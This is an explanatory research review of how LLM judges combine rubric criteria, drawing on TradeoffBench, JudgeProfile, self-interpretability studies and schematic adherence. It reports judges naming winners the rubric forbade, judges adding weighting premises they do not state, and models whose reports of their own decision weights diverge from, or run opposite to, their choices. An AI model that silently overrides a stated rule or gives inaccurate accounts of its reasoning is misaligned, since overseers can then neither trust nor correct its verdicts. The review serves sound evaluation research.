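When a rubric leaves the winner undecided, a grader that names one has to add a premise to the rubric. Pan and colleagues call this explicit completion if the grader states the premise, for instance "I counted all four criteria equally," and silent value completion if it doesn't. The second term describes only the verdict, not what the model intended or how it reached its choice.

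A rubric can also leave the winner undecided because its wording is vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". A judge has to choose one reading of such a term before it can score the criterion. In the campus example, every criterion score is clear, and the rubric lacks only a rule for trading the criteria off against each other.

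Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to study missing trade-offs without vague criteria. It uses 700 small tasks involving addition, comparing numbers, odd or even, number sequences and unit conversion. A program writes the responses and checks them on five pass/fail criteria (correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word). In one pair, both responses correctly answer that 66 is larger than 11. One includes both supporting facts the rubric requires but is too long, and the other is short enough but leaves out one of those facts.

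The benchmark has 4,200 pairs of responses. One response dominates in 2,566 of them, the two have identical scores in 289, and the criteria conflict in the other 1,345. In the main test, the judge receives only five labels that show where each response is better, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same". It never receives the responses themselves, so it cannot misread them.

The prompt also states the rule in full. The judge must name a winner if one response dominates, answer "equal" if all five labels are "same", and answer "underdetermined" if each response is better somewhere. It must not infer weights or priorities, let a severe failure override the rest, or go by the majority of criteria.

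Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with any reasoning mode switched off. All six got every dominance and equality case right, so they could read the labels and use the answer format. They still named winners in conflicts:

| Judge | Conflicts where it named a winner | Same response after swapping | "A" in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
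| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 | 766 |

The last two columns come from a second run in which the researchers swapped responses A and B. A judge with a real preference should pick the same response in both orders. Sometimes the judge answered "A" both times, and so picked a different response each time. Pan and colleagues call these pairs position-locked. They account for most of GLM-4-9B's unsupported winners, and no trade-off between criteria can explain them, because any fixed weighting that favours a response in one order also favours it in the other. In many more pairs, a judge named a winner in one order but not in the other.

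Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed the same when the responses swapped positions. All of them favoured the response that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the prompt had forbidden. In 518 of the conflicts, each response was better on the same number of criteria, and no judge made a stable choice in any of them. Mistral-Small-24B made no stable choices at all, but it partly fits the pattern because it named a winner only when the response with the majority appeared as A.

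In nine pairs, all five judges with any stable choices picked the response that was better on four criteria over the one that was better only on format. That response wins by 0.60 if all five criteria have equal weight, but loses by 0.20 if format has 60% of the weight and the others have 10% each. The prompt did not rule out the second weighting, so the judges were adding their own assumption about the weights.

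The pattern doesn't establish that the models count votes internally, because an equally weighted sum would produce the same choices. Pan and colleagues say that they describe outputs, not a mechanism. Other rules also fit some of the judges. Qwen3-8B's 72 stable choices all match a rule that follows the fourth criterion, and majority is the only rule that fits every judge. The majority rule also doesn't predict when a judge will name a winner. The six judges made a stable majority choice in about 12% of 4,962 opportunities. The 577 choices aren't independent either, because they involve only 282 different pairs.

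### What reasoning changes

These mistakes could come more from misunderstanding the rule than from a tendency to settle conflicts. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving three models every possible combination of differences on five criteria, with reasoning switched on or off. They showed each combination in both orders and in three formats, and ran each version three times, producing 9,720 judgments on conflicts for each reasoning setting.

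The models named an unsupported winner twice with reasoning on and 2,075 times with it off. With reasoning on, they also got every dominance and equality case right, so they weren't just answering "underdetermined" to everything. In one of the two errors, Qwen3-8B missed a criterion that favoured the other response. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B identified a four-to-one conflict but still picked the response that most criteria favoured.

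Presentation strongly affected the results when reasoning was off. Qwen3-8B named winners in 79% of conflicts when it saw a list of labels, but in only 8% when it saw the same information as a table with one row per criterion. The models also got some dominance cases wrong in this test. Much of the problem in the non-reasoning models is therefore that they have trouble applying a rule. A modern judge that reasons before answering largely avoids this problem, at least when someone has already scored the criteria.

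Judging raw text is harder because the judge also has to score the responses on each criterion. Pan and colleagues gave three reasoning judges the full responses for 200 conflicts, each in both orders, along with the same explicit rule. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of the 400 presentations, Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, in none.

### When the rubric has no rule

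Most graders get no instruction to defer. When Pan and colleagues asked the six open-weight models which response was better overall, with "tie" as an option, the models named a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts that a ranking of the criteria couldn't settle. Naming a winner broke no instruction, and the models couldn't state a premise because the prompt allowed only a verdict.

The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol the same 400 presentations without a rule for trade-offs and asked it to compare the responses on each criterion and then overall. It could add an explanation, and it could answer "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 presentations (44%). Its own criterion scores conflicted in all 176, and in 153 those scores were entirely correct, so misreading the responses explains few of the verdicts.

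Of the 176 answers from GPT-6.1-sol, 119 didn't include the premise behind the choice. Among these, 52 contained no explanation, 46 only described the criteria, and 21 called one response better overall without giving a reason. Another 52 answers included a premise, most often that one response was better on more criteria. The remaining five were ambiguous.

The number of criteria on each side largely determined whether GPT-6.1-sol named a winner:

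| Criteria favouring each response | Presentations | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 8 (5%) |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 2 (8%) |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 103 (66%) |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 35 (83%) |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 23 (96%) |

Whenever the model named a winner and one response was better on more criteria, it chose that response. It mostly answered "underdetermined" when the count was tied. The model followed the deferral rule perfectly when given one, but without the rule it behaved much as if a majority of criteria were usually enough to settle a conflict.

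It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond the benchmark. They come from a single frontier model on synthetic tasks, and Pan and colleagues chose the mix of cases, so 44% isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. The two prompts differed in output format as well as in the rule. The prompt also didn't require an explanation, so some of the missing premises may be due to brevity. On real chat responses from the MultiPref dataset, the same model stated a premise in 29 of the 36 conflicts where it named a winner.

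Research on fact-checking suggests the same, though the conflict there is between pieces of evidence rather than criteria. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked LLM judges to label claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

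Xu then tested four newer judges on 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. The judges picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims, even though the prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail, forbade reducing such cases to one side, and gave three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, they picked a side on 59% to 64%.

The judges could often identify the conflict. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. They answered yes for less than 12% of the claims where picking a side was correct. The judges also often picked sides when there was too little evidence, which suggests a general bias against undecided labels. Xu mentions that training and benchmarks may cause this by rewarding a confident guess over an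 admission of uncertainty, but doesn't test it. Two notable weaknesses of the study are that nobody independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels and that Xu turned the newer judges' reasoning off or down as far as possible.

### Is it wrong to pick a winner?

Users often need a winner. A developer has to release one version of a model, and a training method that learns from preferred responses needs one response marked as preferred. Deferring on every conflict would leave many comparisons unused, particularly with long rubrics, where dominance is rare. It would also mean that a correct, complete and well-formatted response fails to beat a wrong and sloppy one just because it ran a word over the limit.

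A grader can defer less and still have specification support if the rubric's owner adds a modest premise, such as that no criterion has half the weight or more. With five pass/fail criteria, a response that is better on four then always beats one that is better on the fifth, because the four together have more than half the weight. This premise settles four-to-one splits but leaves closer ones open. If every case needs a winner, the owner can declare equal weights and a rule for ties.

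A majority rule can pick the same winners whether or not it is declared, but declaring it lets people object to it. Under a majority rule on TradeoffBench, a wrong answer that is complete, concise, well formatted and contains the required word would beat a correct answer that fails on all four. The rubric's owner might accept that in a test of formatting, but would want to know about it in a test of arithmetic.

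A list of criteria without weights arguably implies equal weights. Some rubric graders weight criteria equally, so a model that goes by the majority may be following the same convention. Pan and colleagues treat equal weighting as an added premise. I think they have the better case when the stakes are high, because under equal weighting, splitting one criterion into two doubles its influence. But their evidence doesn't settle what rubric authors usually mean. If a rubric's author did intend equal weights, the majority verdict is correct, and the only fault is that the author didn't write them down.

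Forcing a judge to pick a winner can also produce useful information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, direct comparison was right 79% of the time on pairs where one response was better but the judge's separate scores had tied. But those pairs had a correct answer, whereas a conflict the rubric leaves undecided has none until someone chooses the trade-off.

Other forced choices are mostly noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of responses separately, and the sets' scores differed by an average of less than 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. When asked to compare responses directly, the models still picked winners, but they often changed their pick when the researchers repeated the question. These are small, older models, but the verdict "A is better" doesn't show whether the choice reflects a hidden difference,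 an unstated trade-off or chance.

Checking verdicts against human choices doesn't separate these cases either, because people weigh the criteria differently when the rubric doesn't say how. In 23 MultiPref conflicts, four human raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, but in seven of those conflicts raters chose opposite winners. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that forcing raters to choose one answer hides such disagreement, and propose letting them mark every answer they find reasonable. In a study of toxicity ratings with five commercial models, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. A judge can score well against forced human choices if it happens to make the same trade-off as most raters.

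The best defence of an undeclared choice is that a sensible judge uses context that the rubric omits. Someone who asks how to get to campus, for example, may be standing at a bus stop and want one quick answer. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added follow-up questions and answers about the user to vague questions, such as whether a person asking if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. With this context, agreement between LLM judges rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, some pairs of models swapped places in the rankings, and the judges relied less on surface qualities such as style.

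In that study, though, every judge saw the same explicit context. A judge that supplies its own context has to guess, and two judges can guess differently. The judges in TradeoffBench had no context for the vectors, since they saw neither the question nor the names of the criteria. When a judge has a good reason to favour one response, it can state that reason in a sentence: "The user has high blood pressure, so I put the health warning ahead of brevity." A user without high blood pressure can then correct the premise and get a different verdict.

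## Estimating how much each criterion counts

When a judge doesn't state how it weighs the criteria, an analyst can estimate the weights from many past verdicts. The analyst asks the judge which response is better overall, asks it separately which is clearer, more correct and so on, and then finds the weights that best predict the overall choices from the separate answers.

### Perception and prioritisation

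Two judges can choose different winners because they read the responses differently. One may notice a factual error that the other misses. They can also notice exactly the same differences and disagree about which ones matter most. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call the first stage of a judgment perception and the second prioritisation. To measure perception, they ask a judge which of two responses has more of some attribute, such as clarity, correctness or detail. To measure prioritisation, they fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

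$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k d_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The term $d_k$ is +1 if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no clear answer. The fitted weight $w_k$ estimates that attribute's influence, and $b$ allows for a general lean towards A. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into the probability that the judge prefers A, which is 50% when the total is zero and higher when it is positive. Weights can be negative because more of an attribute isn't always better. Harmfulness, for example, usually gets a negative weight.

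Suppose two judges compare the pasta answers from earlier. Both notice that the curt answer is more accurate and that the other is friendlier and explains more. Neither judge leans towards A or B in general, so $b$ is zero.

| Attribute | Difference (curt minus friendly) | Judge 1's weight | Judge 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Explanation | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Friendly tone | −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
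| Total | | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Chance of choosing the curt answer | | 69% | 31% |

The judges agree on every difference between the answers and still tend to choose different winners.

In a real study the weights are unknown, and a computer searches for the ones that make the judge's recorded choices most probable. Only the relative sizes of the weights show the judge's priorities. Doubling all of Judge 1's weights would raise the 69% to 83% without changing which answer it favours, so their overall size reflects how predictable the judge is. Cao and colleagues divide each judge's weights by their average size before comparing the size of a weight across judges.

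### How far judges agree on attributes

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges compare every pair on 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour. They asked about one attribute per call and ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, for a total of 182.7 million calls. They counted an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times.

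Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that chose the same winner. In one pair about home workouts, eight judges preferred response A and eleven preferred B. All nineteen found B more specific, and all eighteen that gave a consistent answer found A more insightful. These figures leave out the two smallest models, which picked the response shown second about 80% of the time. Including them lowers agreement between judges that chose different winners to 83.6%.

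The average hides large differences between attributes. With all 21 judges, agreement was as follows:

| Attribute | Judges chose the same winner | Judges chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Agreement on factual accuracy was 64.2%, not far above the 50% expected from random answers. Judges also tend to disagree most on the attributes that best predict their verdicts. When judges chose different winners, agreement averaged 76.8% for the quarter of attributes with the largest fitted weights and 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest. Missing an error could lead a judge to choose a different winner, but a judge's overall preference could also influence its answer about accuracy. The agreement figures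 fit both explanations.

The 85.9% agreement also depends heavily on the filter for consistent answers. When two of the 19 judges chose different winners, both had given consistent answers on only 22% of the attribute comparisons, and the 85.9% covers only those. The researchers asked for overall verdicts in just one order, so those were not filtered. When they used a single order for the attributes as well, judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall verdicts. The high agreement therefore holds for differences clear enough that judges give the same answer in either order, but not when less clear ones are included.

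People can also agree more on individual attributes than on the overall choice. In 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed, seven raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons and 57.6% of overall choices. The researchers picked these pairs and attributes by hand, so the figures don't indicate how common this pattern is.

### How much the weights differ

A fitted weight is of little use if it changes with every new sample of verdicts. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, then correlated the two sets. After correcting for the smaller samples, they found reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 for the 19 judges. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Estimation error explains little of the disagreement between judges, because when the researchers simulated 19 judges with identical true weights, the estimated weights correlated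 at 0.94 on average.

Weights might also differ only because the judges gave different attribute answers. To test this, the researchers refitted every judge's choices using one shared set of answers, the majority's. The correlation between judges stayed low, at 0.58, and the shared answers predicted each judge's choices almost as well as the judge's own answers did (82.0% against 82.2%).

In this shared version, all 19 judges gave positive weights to correctness and strategy quality, but their priorities varied. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave a weight of 0.52 to following instructions and 0.33 to the correctness of the final answer. In the logistic model, a lead on following instructions multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.7, and a lead on correctness by about 1.4. The older Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Replacing one Gemma judge with the other may therefore change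 the trade-offs in a benchmark without changing the rubric.

Judges can also choose different winners without any recorded disagreement about attributes. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges both answered consistently on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

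Different priorities may not explain all of that 14.5%. The judges could have disagreed about any of the other attributes, or agreed on the direction of a difference but not its size. Each overall verdict also came from a single call, so some would probably change if the researchers repeated it. The figure falls to about 12% without the two smallest models, and to 7.5% when the judges must agree on at least 40 attributes, although that stricter requirement also changes which responses qualify.

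Another check suggests that how a judge perceives the attributes matters at least as much as how it weights them. A judge's own attribute answers and fitted weights predicted 82.2% of its choices. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the researchers used another judge's weights, and to 73.9% when they used different attribute answers. They caution that the two substitutions aren't equally large changes, so the comparison can't show which stage causes more disagreement.

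### What a fitted weight means

Psychologists have fitted similar equations to human judgments since the 1950s. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes policy capturing, in which a person judges many cases whose features vary, and researchers estimate from the judgments how much each feature counts. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) applied the idea to clinicians who combine test scores, symptoms and other information into a diagnosis. "Paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, an equation can reproduce a clinician's diagnoses without resembling the thinking behind them. Cao and colleagues also caution that the weights fitted to LLM judges describe behaviour, not internal computation.

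Even if fitted weights only describe behaviour, they can reveal differences between models that accuracy hides. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had ten language models decide 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each described by 45 yes-or-no features. They fitted weights to the court's decisions and to each model's, then measured how similar each model's weights were to the court's on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. In a second study, on German loan applications, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%.

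A model can also represent a relevant feature internally but use it in the wrong direction. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, when judging the authorship of short chat messages, most of the post-trained models tested weighted the available cues in the opposite direction to the one that predicted the truth. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity used the same cues in the right direction, so the information was present in the models.

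Fitted weights are harder to interpret when attributes tend to occur together. If the more detailed response is also the more complete one in 95% of pairs, only the other 5% can show which of the two attributes the judge favours. In a sample of 1,000 pairs that leaves 50, and a few chance verdicts among them could shift weight from one attribute to the other. Cao and colleagues used a list with many overlapping attributes, including depth, breadth, detail, elaboration and completeness. Their weights were reliable across the whole collection, but when they fitted each dataset separately, the correlation between weights from two halves of the data fell to between 0.19 and 0.78. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* describes the same problem in research on human judges, where different measures of a cue's importance often disagree when cues are correlated.

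The weights also depend on which attributes the analyst lists. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student preferred small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason. If the list omits the real reason, the model will attribute its influence to whichever listed attributes are correlated with it. A weight close to zero also doesn't prove that a judge ignored an attribute. Beckstead, who studies human judgment, warns that a study may be too small to detect the attribute's effect.

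A regression can predict a judge's verdicts well even if the judge doesn't add up weighted attributes. Steeply declining weights can give the same verdicts as a lexicographic rule, and a single weight can average two different responses to the same attribute. Suppose a judge values a clear explanation only when the answer is correct. The regression would give clarity a moderate weight, which is too low for correct answers and too high for wrong ones. Human judgments also show nonlinear patterns like this. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgments and found that equations that included how widely a patient's test scores varied fitted better than a linear one. Cao and colleagues accept that LLM judges may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next or let attributes interact.

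### Testing for a strict order of priority

To find out whether a judge ranks its criteria strictly or averages them, an analyst needs comparisons on which the two rules disagree. The strict (lexicographic) rule, which psychologists call "take-the-best", ignores the size of the lead on the deciding criterion, as *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out. The analyst can therefore give response A a lead on the most important criterion and B a large lead on each of the others, then shrink A's lead in steps.

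In the table below, B leads by 0.40 on each of three less important criteria. The threshold rule is lexicographic but ignores leads of 0.10 or less. The weighted average gives correctness a weight of 0.55 and each of the other criteria 0.15.

| A's lead on correctness | Lexicographic | Lexicographic with threshold | Weighted average | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A | A | A | B |
| 0.20 | A | A | B | B |
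| 0.05 | A | B | B | B |

Each rule gives a different set of verdicts, but the analyst doesn't know the judge's weights in advance. With a weight of 0.70 on correctness and 0.10 on each other criterion, the weighted average would give the same three verdicts as the threshold rule. Halving B's leads distinguishes the two rules. The verdict under a weighted average depends only on the ratio between the leads, so the point at which it changes also halves, from about 0.17 to 0.09. Under the threshold rule, the verdict still changes at 0.10.

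Because a judge's verdicts vary, the test needs differences of several sizes, several repetitions, and each pair of responses in both orders. The responses must also differ in controlled ways, which is difficult with real text. For instance, adding detail to an answer can make it less clear.

No published study appears to have run such a test on LLM judges, or to have compared how well lexicographic, majority and weighted rules fit their verdicts. The weights in *JudgeProfile* offer some indirect evidence against a strict ranking. Weights can imitate a strict ranking only if each one is larger than all the lower ones combined. For Gemma-4-31B, the three largest positive weights were 0.52, 0.41 and 0.33, so leads on the second and third attributes together outweigh a lead on the first. The same is true of the other 18 judges. However, a judge that followed a strict order but changed it from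 prompt to prompt could produce similar weights. Cao and colleagues also asked the judges how large each difference was but didn't analyse the answers, so some of the data for a better test may already exist.

Studies of other choices by language models give mixed evidence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of models choose between options with conflicting strengths, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, compared with 69.2% for equal weights and 63.4% for a rule that counted how many attributes favored each option. The counting rule was at a disadvantage because it always chose option A when the count was tied. Still, these models were clearly doing more than counting. That can't be said of the stable choices in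 TradeoffBench, where the judges never learned how large the differences were.

Freedman and Toni didn't fit a lexicographic rule to the choices, but some of the weights they estimated make such a rule unlikely. With three levels per attribute, a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic rule only if the top attribute has more than two thirds of the total weight. The top attribute had 40% for Qwen3-14B choosing between policies and 38% for Ministral-3-14B choosing between software. A more flexible model with interactions between attributes predicted choices only slightly better than the weighted sum, at 80.6%, although it had few examples of each combination to learn from.

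Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When neither bundle was better item by item, the ranking didn't determine the answer. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had twenty, and they seldom labeled this an assumption.

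The different inputs may explain the conflicting results. Hosseini and colleagues supplied a ranking without sizes, which makes a lexicographic rule easy to apply, while Freedman and Toni supplied levels without a ranking. People also change rules depending on the information they have. According to *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), people who know which direction is good for each attribute, but not which attributes matter most, tend to weight them equally. If LLM judges behave similarly, numbering a rubric's criteria by importance could change the aggregation rule as well as the weights, but nobody seems to have tested this.

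### Asking a model for its weights

It would be much easier to ask a judge how heavily it weighs each criterion, but its answer might not be accurate. Researchers have studied the accuracy of such answers by training models to have known preferences.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights, for example on ceiling height and floor area. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices, used these to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Models without the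 training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but it means the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the estimated weights.

Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not in those examples. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

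A model can learn to weigh criteria as intended and still misreport the weights it uses. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at different stages of training. At an early stage, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the target weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports of the weights. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with the weights implied by their choices.

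Even an accurate report may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training could store a fact about the preference, such as that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and the model could later retrieve it. Atkinson and colleagues found that the components that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in models that reported accurately than in the others, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. This suggests that the accurate reports drew partly on the same information as the choices.

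People have only partial insight into their own weights too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* adds that reported and fitted weights can match poorly for other reasons, such as inconsistent judgments or an analyst measuring different attributes from the ones the person had in mind. A mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily mean the report is wrong.

None of these experiments asked a judge about its grading, but Freedman and Toni tested something close to the explanation a judge might give with a verdict. They had models choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most. The named attribute was the one with the largest fitted contribution 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied. To test which attribute mattered more when the two differed, the researchers removed one attribute at a time from the options in 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute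 with the largest fitted contribution changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36%.

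## Whether graders keep criteria separate and follow their own scores

When a judge reports criterion scores along with its verdict, an auditor should be able to trace the verdict back to those scores. This can fail in two ways. The judge may let one quality influence its score on another, such as by marking the friendly pasta answer as accurate because it is pleasant to read. Or it may score every criterion correctly but give a verdict that doesn't follow from the scores.

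### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measure the second failure with schematic adherence, the share of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. They first fit a linear regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the judge's score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is a fitted weight and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. They then fit a polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of the scores:

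$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j} \beta_{jj} f_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} f_{ij} f_{il} + \varepsilon_i$$

The products let one criterion count for more when another is high. With five criteria, the first formula has five weights and the second has 20. The fit of each is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two values. It equals 1 if the formula reproduces every verdict, and 0 if the scores predict no better than guessing the average each time. Fitted weights show which criteria seem to matter, while schematic adherence shows how much of the verdict those weights account for.

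Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares models' answers to 500 difficult user questions with a baseline model's answers. In a single reply, the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and gave an overall verdict. It made all six judgments on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

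| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

These judges are now obsolete, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) still cites the figures, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is more favourable. In Pan and colleagues' synthetic tasks, GPT-6.1-sol never picked a winner against the majority of criteria, though those criteria were far simpler to judge than style.

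The unexplained variance almost vanished when Feuer and colleagues looked at whole models instead of single verdicts. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo ratings, which give each model one number. The ratings on the five criteria then explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues regard this as false stability that hides the disorder in the individual verdicts. Averaging partly explains the high figure, since random errors on hundreds of questions tend to cancel out. The set also contained only about a dozen models, and a formula with five weights will fit a dozen numbers quite well whatever they are.

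### Why verdicts may not fit the formula

A judge can follow its own scores and still show low schematic adherence. The prompt told the judges to choose weights suited to each task, but the regression fits one set of weights to all tasks. Suppose a judge bases each verdict on a single criterion, chosen according to the task, and uses each of five uncorrelated criteria equally often. Every verdict follows exactly from its scores, yet the regression explains only 20% of the variance, and the polynomial terms don't help. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* interprets low adherence as deviation from the rubric that no weighting of the criteria can capture, which is too strong because weights that vary by task would capture all of it in this example.

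A judge could also follow a nonlinear rule, such as taking the lowest score as its verdict. With five independent, evenly spread scores, the linear formula would then explain 43% of the variance and the polynomial one 77%. In the experiment, the polynomial's extra terms added less than four percentage points for every judge, so a rule like this probably isn't the main explanation.

Some of the unexplained variance is noise. When DeepSeek-R1-32B graded without reasoning, the software couldn't extract an answer from about 13% to 17% of its replies, and the researchers counted these as "no preference". The rate for GPT-4o-mini was below 0.1%, so part of the gap between the two models comes from formatting rather than judgment.

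To help separate these explanations, an analyst could give the judge its own criterion scores along with the two responses and ask for the overall verdict several times. If the verdict kept changing, noise would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same but the formula couldn't predict it, that would suggest the judge was using task-specific weights, a more complicated rule or something outside the rubric.

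### When criteria rise and fall together

Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged across the four judges. Correlations this high leave little conflict for an aggregation rule to resolve. If the differences between responses on five criteria are normally distributed, 94% of comparisons contain a conflict when the differences are uncorrelated, but only about 25% do when every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.93, and the opposing differences are then mostly small. A weighted sum, a majority rule and a lexicographic rule will therefore usually pick the same winner when correlations are this high.

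High schematic adherence is reassuring only if the judge can also tell the criteria apart. A judge that formed one overall impression and copied it into all five scores would have almost perfect adherence, because its verdict would match its scores, but those scores would not measure the separate qualities.

High correlations between the criteria also weaken the defence that the judges changed their weights from task to task. If all five criteria agree, a judge that uses one at a time will reach nearly the same verdict whichever it uses. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.93 raises the explained share of the variance from 20% to 94%. If the correlations hold for individual comparisons, most of the unexplained variance must come from noise or from influences outside the five scores. Changing weights remain a plausible explanation if the correlations hold mainly for averages over many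 questions.

The correlations may also partly reflect real differences in quality between the models. One set of models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers were probably worse on nearly every criterion. Any competent judge would give correlated scores across criteria to models that far apart.

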